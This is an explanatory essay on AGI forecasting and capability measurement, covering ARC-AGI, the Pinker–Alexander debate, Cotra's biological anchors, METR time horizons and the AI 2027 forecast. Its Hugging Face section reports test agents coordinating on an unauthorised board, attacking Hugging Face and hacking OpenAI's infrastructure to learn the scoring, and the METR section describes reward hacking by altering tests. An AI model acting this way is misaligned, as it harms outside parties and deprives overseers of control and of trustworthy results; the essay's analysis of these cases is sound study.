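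This is strong evidence that models are getting better at the things people test them on. It doesn't show whether intelligence is one quantity, because the formula assumes that each model has a single ability. It also doesn't support Wang's count to 1,000, because the index has no natural zero. A model at 160 isn't twice as able as one at 80, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

### Chollet's octopus

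François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a different objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence only makes sense in relation to a particular body, environment and set of problems. A newborn human brain put into an octopus at the bottom of the sea, he wrote, would probably not last more than a few days. He also thought that most of what looks like individual human intelligence is in books, tools and other people, so a brilliant child raised by wolves would not discover calculus.

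Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that we live in one particular world, not the average of all possible ones, and that this world has many regularities. He argued that a mind that is good at finding them in one place can use them in another. Human brains evolved to deal with the savanna, yet people designed submarines that let them survive at the bottom of the sea.

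In 2019 Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows, so a program that has memorised a million chess games isn't intelligent just because it wins. To measure this he wrote ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples, works out the rule that turns one grid into another, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. GPT-3 solved none of them, and GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved about 5%.

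In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, which Chollet called a surprising and important advance. The following year he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had cut his forecast for AGI from about ten years away to about five. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was solving 98% of the original puzzles for 52 cents each.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI scored 0.5%. So at that point the grid-puzzle column in the invented table was nearly accurate, and a rather basic human ability barely showed in the models' scores. But the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30% in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in September.

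Astra scored much higher, 99.9%, with a different harness, the software that manages what a model remembers and does between steps. This result supports both sides. The same model was much more capable in a better environment, as one would expect from Chollet's view of intelligence. But engineers could supply that environment easily enough, and AI had gone from almost nothing to a good score in half a year on a test designed around its weaknesses. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

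### Who predicted what

Pinker and Marcus have a poor record of predicting which AI failures will last. In the 2022 discussion, Marcus noted that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies would be on a table if somebody put down two and then another. Alexander said later models would get such questions right, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly. In 2023 Pinker pointed to a chatbot that couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Three years later, OpenAI says an unreleased model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

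When a new model correctly answers a question that an earlier one got wrong, that is slightly weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because once a critic publishes a question, the answer can end up in the next model's training data. But that can't explain success on new Olympiad problems, let alone on unsolved ones.

Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and that he didn't expect AI companies to release their products so recklessly, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a report by The Decoder.

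Marcus did better when he was less specific. In December 2022 he correctly predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up, reason unreliably and be hard to control. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he says AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, but he doesn't think extinction by 2030 is one to worry about. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling Coxon's account of the AI companies "disconcerting (and plausible)", though he disagrees with Coxon about the timing.

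Alexander was right that the models would improve, but his explanation has proved less accurate. He told Marcus in 2022 that an AI's intelligence depends on its size and the amount of training data, much as an animal's depends on its neurons. Size did matter, but companies also improved their models by training them to reason at length and by building better harnesses, so parameters and data alone don't explain much of the progress since 2024. Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of his estimate of the odds of extinction. Robbins reports that Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".

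### Whether a clever machine would want to win

Pinker's claim that AI won't try to take over doesn't depend on his view of how capable it will become. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that doom stories confuse intelligence with motivation. Like Verdon and Andreessen, he points out that machines didn't get their drives from evolution as people did. In 2022 he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". According to IT之家, he made a similar complaint about the paperclip maximiser in his September letter.

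A reader commenting under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objects that Pinker ignores instrumental convergence, the LessWrong argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and stay switched on. A company, for example, might buy out its rivals just to raise profits, without any lust for domination. Few people on LessWrong argue that intelligence itself makes an AI power-hungry, which is the claim Pinker's point refutes.

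In the same book, Pinker finds it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to outwit humanity yet so stupid that it misunderstands a request for paperclips. But an AI could understand the request and still pursue a different goal, just as a tax lawyer can know what the legislature intended and still use a loophole. Pinker's own theory of intelligence also weakens his argument. If a mind is a collection of mechanisms, each good at some problems and bad at others, it could easily combine brilliant engineering with terrible judgement. That combination would be more surprising if intelligence were a single general factor.

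Pinker also thought it absurd that people clever enough to build such a machine would give it control of the world without testing it first. He still trusts careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. This may be good advice, but it only protects people if companies follow it, which is why his admission about reckless companies matters. Alexander also wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down.

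Finally, Pinker distrusts long arguments. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complains that people worried about AI add "one dubious assumption after another". His objection is reasonable. If a disaster needs five steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is only 33%. But 33% is the top of Alexander's range, and he considers that high enough to worry about. To get the risk down to 1%, the average step would have to be about 40% likely, so Pinker has to show that particular steps are improbable, not just that there are several. There may also be more than one route to disaster, which would raise the total risk.

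### The Hugging Face attack

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gave both sides a real case to argue about. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, adds that the agents also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. He cautions that OpenAI restricted METR's access, so outsiders know only part of what happened.

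Singal reads the attack as a real, low-stakes example of the instrumental convergence that doomers had predicted. The agents pursued their task single-mindedly and broke the law on the way, without any malice towards Hugging Face.

Someone who shares Pinker's outlook can read the attack differently. Pinker counts AI agents without proper constraints among the real dangers, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks. A company that loses track of hundreds of its agents has an obvious engineering problem. Better isolation and monitoring might have stopped the attack, which did not require a godlike intelligence.

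Both readings can be true. The attack is fairly good evidence against Pinker's argument about motives, since the agents did a great deal of harm in pursuit of a test score and showed no sign of wanting to dominate anyone. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Engineers contained these agents after discovering them, but whether engineers could contain far more capable ones depends on how much better AI gets at hiding, planning and hacking. An AI could become dangerously good at those three things while remaining bad at many others, so Pinker could be right that intelligence isn't a single scale and still have reason to worry.

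## Dating advanced AI by extending a trend

LessWrong writers who expect AGI within a few years often choose a quantity that has grown steadily, estimate how much of it AGI will need, and extend the trend to see when it reaches that level. This works only if the trend continues and the estimate of what AGI needs is correct. Two such trends have had far more influence than the rest. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra extended the growth of computing power and got a date around 2050, which LessWrong writers now generally consider much too late. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and people who extend that trend usually get much earlier dates.

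### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wrote her report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defines this as software that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. This definition concerns AI's effects rather than its abilities, but people often quote her dates as dates for AGI.

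Computer scientists count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI, and then the year when somebody could afford that many.

For the first estimate she looked to biology, and above all to the human brain. She estimated how much computation a brain does each second and assumed that a transformative AI would need roughly as much. Training costs far more than running the finished system, because the AI has to practise on a huge number of examples:

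training computation = (FLOP per second of thinking) × (seconds of thinking per example) × (number of examples)

With round numbers of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and 10¹³ examples, training needs 10²⁹ FLOP if each example takes the AI one second. It needs about 4 × 10³² if the AI has to work for an hour before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded, and about 3 × 10³⁶ if it has to work for a year. Cotra didn't know which length was right, so she included versions ranging from seconds to years. She also included some stranger comparisons, such as all the computation done by animals' nervous systems while humans were evolving, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes. She then weighted the comparisons and combined them.

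For the second estimate she extended three trends. Chips get cheaper, companies spend more on them, and researchers find algorithms that get the same result from less computation. Multiplying the three together gives the growth of "effective compute". If effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, then

years to wait = log(computation needed / computation available now) / log(g)

Cotra's version was more elaborate because she let the trends slow over time and gave a range of dates. Her 169-page report puts the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten.

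In 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to 2040, as McAleese (2022) notes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* Her most important reason was that she now required less of a transformative AI. She had assumed it would have to do nearly everything a scientist can do from a computer. Now she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most AI research, because AI would then quickly learn to do the rest.

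### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is mostly an imaginary conversation with people who had forecast AI by extending trends. The first is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec estimated that a brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, and he extended a graph of computer speeds to see when machines would match it. His hardware forecast was very good, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but they were nowhere near human intelligence.

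Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Only the first follows a trend that is easy to plot. A forecaster who doesn't know the other two can predict the available computing power correctly until 2050 and still be wrong about AGI by decades.

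He adds that nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain uses. Machines use energy very differently from brains, and he expects them to use computation just as differently. The comparison is a little unfair, because by 2020 developers had found that language models improved in a regular way as they spent more computation on training, and they had no such evidence about 20 watts. But it shows that matching a brain on one resource needn't produce a mind.

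Yudkowsky also teases Cotra with Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts AI thirty years away. Her 2020 report gave a median forecast of about 2050.

Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's founder, defended Cotra's report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* and in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, treating it as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra had estimated the cost of one crude route to transformative AI. Karnofsky argues that by the time anyone could afford that route, somebody would probably have taken it or a cheaper one that nobody had thought of yet. He therefore doesn't think unknown methods undermine the estimate, because they would only make AI arrive sooner.

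Yudkowsky also replied that the crude route might not work no matter how much was spent on it. He suspected that the exact GPT design, at brain size, would stall at roughly the level one would expect of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender. So far Karnofsky looks closer to the truth, because GPT-4's successors are far better than it was. But developers also changed how they train them, so nobody has run the precise test Yudkowsky described.

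However, an upper bound of 2052 is little help to anybody deciding what to do this decade, because it is consistent with AI arriving in 2027. Cotra had also called her numbers "a rough central estimate", which is a stronger claim than an upper bound. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within 15 years. He thinks this disagreement is fine for a tool meant to inform a judgement. A sceptic could reasonably reply that the tool doesn't measure very much if one user can still expect transformative AI in 2035 and another in 2060.

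Karnofsky makes a better point about Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. Yudkowsky seemed to expect it between about 2025 and 2040. If Yudkowsky is right, Moravec did rather well, at least compared with everyone who thought AGI was science fiction.

### The input that went wrong

Alexander returned to the report in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thinks Cotra got most of the hard parts right, including the enormous growth in spending on data centres, but that one input made her forecast date wrong. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's later data put the figure at about 200%, meaning efficiency tripled each year.

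Cotra had relied mainly on a paper about image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computation newer programs needed to match the score of AlexNet, a famous program from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving every 16 months or an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra suspected that researchers would progress more slowly on something as hard as transformative AI, so she lowered the figure. Later research suggested that progress is instead much faster at the frontier than on old, easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements.

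She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other major input. Soon after the report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist noticed this and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that she had used single values instead of ranges for inputs like algorithms. With a range, she would have given more weight to very early dates.

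A small error in a yearly growth rate compounds into a large one over decades. Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Here is how long it would take to close that gap at four constant growth rates, starting in 2020.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
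| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |
| 12 times | 11 | 2031 |

Alexander compares the middle two rates, which are what Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson expected and what Epoch measured. The outer two come from *Takeoff Speeds Update*, which makes the same comparison for Davidson's model alone. In 2023, Davidson extended Cotra's work to include the help that AI would give to AI research. *Takeoff Speeds Update* puts newer data into his model, which moves its date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to about 2030.

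Alexander, apparently referring to this calculation, is impressed that correcting a couple of inputs gives a date that still looks sensible six years later. But Epoch's growth rates move the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure that *Takeoff Speeds Update* itself calls "hard to ground empirically".

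Alexander and his critics disagree about how much credit this leaves for Yudkowsky. Alexander says no new kind of AI has made Cotra's measurements irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* answers that reasoning models such as o1 came close to doing so in 2024. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A forecaster watching only training computation would have missed much of the improvement. A commenter under the post replies that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace bigger training runs forever.

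The same post makes fun of the nematodes. Alexander had said that the strange comparisons roughly cancel out, so removing them barely changes the median. The post compares this to an economist whose forecast gives some weight to the Second Coming and some to helpful aliens, and who says the two cancel out. The median may be unaffected, but an employer would start to question the rest of the economist's work.

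Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date for AGI deserved little trust and was probably too late. But he offered no way to calculate a better one, whereas other people could at least find and correct Cotra's mistake. AGI hasn't arrived, so the matter isn't settled.

### How METR measures task length

METR's researchers give AI real tasks and see how long the tasks are before it starts to fail, which doesn't require knowing anything about brains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would take, because the researchers needed a single measure for tasks as different as answering a one-second question and spending a day on a machine-learning problem.

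To measure how long a task takes people, METR hires people who work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks that nobody has timed reliably, it uses an expert's estimate.

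Each AI model then tries every task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight attempts for the original study, and METR now makes six. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results, much like the one behind Epoch's capabilities index:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp[−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)])

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon. When t equals H, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. Suppose H is 60 minutes and b has an invented value of 0.6. The AI should succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour ones. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 12 minutes.

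A horizon of an hour describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works on them. It often finishes several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies by task rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks lasting from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

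The researchers plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double along that line. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes in November 2025. That is six and a half doublings in 32 months, or roughly one every 150 days. METR's line through all the leading models it had measured since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days.

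### The measurements of 2025 and 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though perhaps every four months in 2024. The current version of the paper gives OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes.

In January 2026 METR changed its tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an increase from 170 tasks to 228, and gives these doubling times in days:

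| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The top row hardly changes, partly because METR didn't retest the models from before 2023. In the other rows, the trend becomes noticeably faster even though the AI models hadn't changed. With the new tasks, two versions of GPT-4 looked 35% and 57% worse, while GPT-5 looked 55% better. METR thinks the new selection is an improvement but says the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

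On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following random noise in the data. The correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut delays every later projected milestone by less than six weeks, so the correction matters much less than the choice of tasks.

METR then put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because METR has too few tasks that long.

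### One starting point, three doubling times

We can see how much the doubling time matters by starting from a five-hour horizon in late November 2025, roughly that of Opus 4.5. A working week is 40 hours, a working month about 167 and a working year about 2,000.

| Doubling time | Week-long tasks | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | August 2027 | November 2028 | December 2030 |
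| 4 months | November 2026 | July 2027 | October 2028 |
| 89 days | August 2026 | February 2027 | January 2028 |

The dates for year-long tasks are almost three years apart. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were both slightly ahead of even the 89-day line, but their scores come from the end of the scale where METR considers its measurements least reliable.

Three years is a small gap compared with the decades separating the estimates of readers of Cotra's report. It is harder to decide which column's task length counts as AGI. Alexander doubts that AI needs to manage year-long tasks, because people can usually split big projects into shorter pieces, and he notes that many employees at AI companies probably don't stay a year. He reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that serious self-improvement would begin once AI could manage tasks lasting between a few weeks and a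 few months.

The date also depends on how reliable the AI must be. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that the length of tasks AI can do would keep doubling every 170 days, and estimated that AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. The post expresses little confidence in this estimate. Growth in computing power may slow near the end of that period, but progress may speed up as AI begins to automate research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's horizons. The project has given a lot of weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

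### Objections to METR's trend

Marcus objects to the 50% bar, arguing that an accountant who got half of their clients' tax returns wrong would soon have no clients. METR answers that it can't measure a 99% horizon well, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would spoil the result. METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so it expects higher bars to show a similar trend.

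If METR is right, Marcus's objection implies later dates but the same slope. The delay could still be long. In the invented example, where the 50% horizon was an hour, the 99% horizon would be only 18 seconds. The model would need more than seven further doublings to do hour-long tasks with a 99% success rate, which would take about two and a half years at four months per doubling. People can accept a lower success rate when checking an answer takes much less work than producing it, as is often the case with a program that either runs or doesn't.

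METR also has few long tasks. Its January suite contained 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. People had completed and timed only five of them, one fewer than before, and the times for the rest are estimates. METR said it was working on more long tasks. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The trend is easier to defend than any single point on it, because an error that affected every model equally would leave the doubling time unchanged, though an error that affected only the longest tasks would change it.

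METR's tasks also differ from most jobs. They are mostly software, machine-learning and security tasks, each with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can mark, whereas most jobs involve colleagues, half-remembered conversations and goals that nobody has written down. METR agrees with nearly all of this. It likens its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project could work faster. It has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests on it.

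METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) finds that horizons also grew exponentially in other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, but from very different starting points, and the data were often worse. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of office work is a hundred times shorter than for software, and grows just as fast, it is between six and seven doublings behind. That is a lag of about 19 months if horizons double every 89 days, or nearly four years if they double every seven months. AI would therefore become able to do different jobs in different years, which a single date for AGI doesn't show.

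Cheating has made the results harder to interpret. An AI that can't fix a program may instead alter the test that checks it, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software to search for this, then has several people review the suspicious attempts and change the scores where necessary. The scores still depend on how METR counts cheating. If a model solves 40 out of 100 long tasks honestly and cheats on 20 more, its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR throws those attempts out. The model's horizon would then be below, above or exactly at the length of those tasks, respectively. In June 2026 METR said that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The Hugging Face agents were also trying to get a test score, so the problem probably won't go away as models get better.

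None of these objections shows that progress will slow. Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for years, like the spread of a new virus before it runs short of people to infect. METR's researchers tried other curves in 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a particular date. They don't fit a curve that levels off because they have seen no slowdown, and without one, a tiny change in the data would enormously change the estimated ceiling. That is a sensible reason to leave out such a curve, but it also means that the data can't be used to estimate where growth will level off.

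### Forecasters who read the trends differently

Forecasts of AGI have been much less steady than the trend in METR's graph. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI and other global problems, recalls that in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, forecasters expected AGI very soon, but in the second half of the year they pushed their dates back even further than before. Yet METR's January table shows the longest time horizon rising at roughly the usual rate, from 121 minutes for o3 in April to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November.

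Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a track record, has two main questions about AGI. In July 2026 about 1,800 forecasters put "weakly general AI" at August 2028, and about 1,900 put the "first general AI system" at October 2032. The weak version is a single system that can pass a Turing test, do well on a reading test and an American school maths exam, and learn an old video game. The strong version must pass a harder Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and have the robotic skill to assemble a model car from its instructions, but like the weak version, it doesn't have to be able to keep a job.

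The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, sets a much higher bar for AGI: it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such an AI existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. Without that assumption, the experts sound more sceptical, because their forecasts imply only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050.

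Different definitions explain much of this gap. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every job. The two milestones sound almost the same, but the estimates are 69 years apart. Even when the definition stays the same, a change of wording can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years.

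But forecasts differ even when people use the same definition. In *AI Timelines*, three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said four years, Cotra said 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch said 40. They had seen much the same graphs but disagreed about how much a job requires beyond what it takes to score well on a test.

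The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to make the experts' dates earlier, but it isn't clear by how much, because someone could be badly wrong about next year's test scores and still be right that some professions will take decades to automate.

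## The AI 2027 forecast and titotal's audit of its model

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the next few years. In the story, an American company builds an AI in March 2027 that can do all the company's programming. The AI speeds up the company's research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. AI kills everyone in one of the story's two endings.

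Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. One of the story's five research supplements forecast when the AI programmer would arrive, largely by extending METR's trend. That June, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this supplement and the roughly 300 lines of code behind it.

### Two models of a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, try to predict when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. A superhuman coder doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running, so it isn't a complete AI researcher.

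Their simpler model works like this:

1. Start with a time horizon of 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could complete 80% of the time.
2. Choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years.
3. Assume that the horizon doubles in 4.5 months at first. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling would take equally long, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.
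4. Add about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models in-house than the public can see.
5. Shorten the wait to allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

A computer draws most of these inputs at random from wide ranges and repeats the calculation thousands of times, which gives a spread of dates.

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, timed against the best programmers. METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers are slower than the best programmers, so he required a much longer horizon of ten years on METR's scale.

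Lifland preferred the second model because it deals directly with the messiness of real work. It starts from the point when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds time for each remaining obstacle. Lifland's estimates included three months for handling very large programs, six for working without ready-made tests, and five and a half for anything he hadn't thought of.

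These were the median dates in April 2025, with 80% ranges in brackets. FutureSearch is a group of professional forecasters.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler model | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Second model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Everything considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

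The bottom row is later because Lifland and Jurkovic thought that factors the models left out, such as wars and recessions, would probably cause delays. Kokotajlo's overall median was 2028. So even *AI 2027*'s own writers mostly expected the superhuman coder after 2027. The first footnote calls the scenario "something like our mode", meaning the single most likely outcome. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 8% has a mode of 2027 but a median of 2030.

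The team had chosen 2027 from a cruder estimate before they finished the models, so the models supported the date but didn't produce it. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, one team member explains that it was too late to rewrite the story to happen a year later.

### How a curve reaches infinity in 45 months

The controversial part is the third step. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, then n doublings take

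T + Tr + Tr² + … + Trⁿ⁻¹ = T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, this comes to 45(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving for the horizon H after t months, with H₀ as the starting horizon, gives

H(t) = H₀(1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

which goes to infinity at t = 45.

Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 11 doublings. That would take about 49 months if every doubling took equally long, and about 31 months if each took 10% less time than the one before.

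The time horizons below follow three curves that start at 15 minutes and don't account for AI speeding up research. The first curve uses METR's long-run doubling time of seven months.

| Months from start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | 4.5 months, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 49 minutes | 95 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 24 | 2.7 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
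| 36 | 8.8 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |

After a year, the second and third curves are too close for METR to tell apart. After three years, one projects an AI that can do tasks that take a person a week and a half of work, while the other projects one that can do tasks that take five years.

The superexponential curve also makes the second step nearly irrelevant. Lifland's 80% range for the horizon a superhuman coder would need ran from one month to 1,200 years. The steady curve reaches those two horizons after about 42 and 104 months, while the superexponential curve reaches them after 28 and 41.

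### Reasons for choosing this curve

titotal argued that anyone who uses a curve like this needs strong grounds for it, and that Lifland and Jurkovic's were weak. One of their arguments pointed the wrong way. They had noted that companies used to sit on finished models for longer, and thought this made the case for accelerating growth stronger. But suppose two models came out 12 months apart, and the company had finished the first seven months before its release and the second only one month before. The real gap between them was 18 months, so progress was slower than it looked. The authors accepted this and removed the argument.

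The AI 2027 forecasters had also cited the faster doubling in METR's data for 2024–25 as evidence of superexponential growth. titotal replied that the speed-up might be a blip, or a permanent move to a faster but steady rate. In their full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) agree that it isn't strong evidence for a superexponential.

AI 2027 relies more on two other arguments. The first is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Answering a one-minute question about chemistry doesn't help much with a one-minute question about tax law, because each mostly depends on knowing a particular fact. But anyone who can plan a two-year project, divide it up, and notice when it has gone wrong has most of the skills needed for a four-year one. titotal doubted that this applies to AI, which learns from examples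 and has far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Zvi agreed with AI 2027, at least for an AI that has already learned the basic parts of the work.

The second argument is that a sufficiently good AI would have an infinite horizon. This follows fairly naturally from METR's definition, in which an AI's 80% horizon is the task length beyond which its success rate drops below 80%. If an AI was so much better than people that it succeeded 85% of the time on tasks of any length, its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if AI ever gets that good, growth must at some point be faster than exponential.

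I wouldn't put it more strongly, because the argument doesn't establish when growth becomes superexponential. Lifland's intuition, based on his experience of programming, is that the effect becomes substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. In the original model it could begin with tasks that take 15 minutes. When he estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied, they suggested that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons. He kept the curve because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple. Even so, he and his co-authors now think they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

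titotal also objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered the 10% as a single number with no range around it. It matters a great deal. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity after 56 months instead of 45, and if it takes 15% less, after only 30. Lifland added a range in May 2025, and it delayed his median by just one month, because the faster and slower values largely offset each other. That is a good defence of the median, though not of the original decision to leave the range out.

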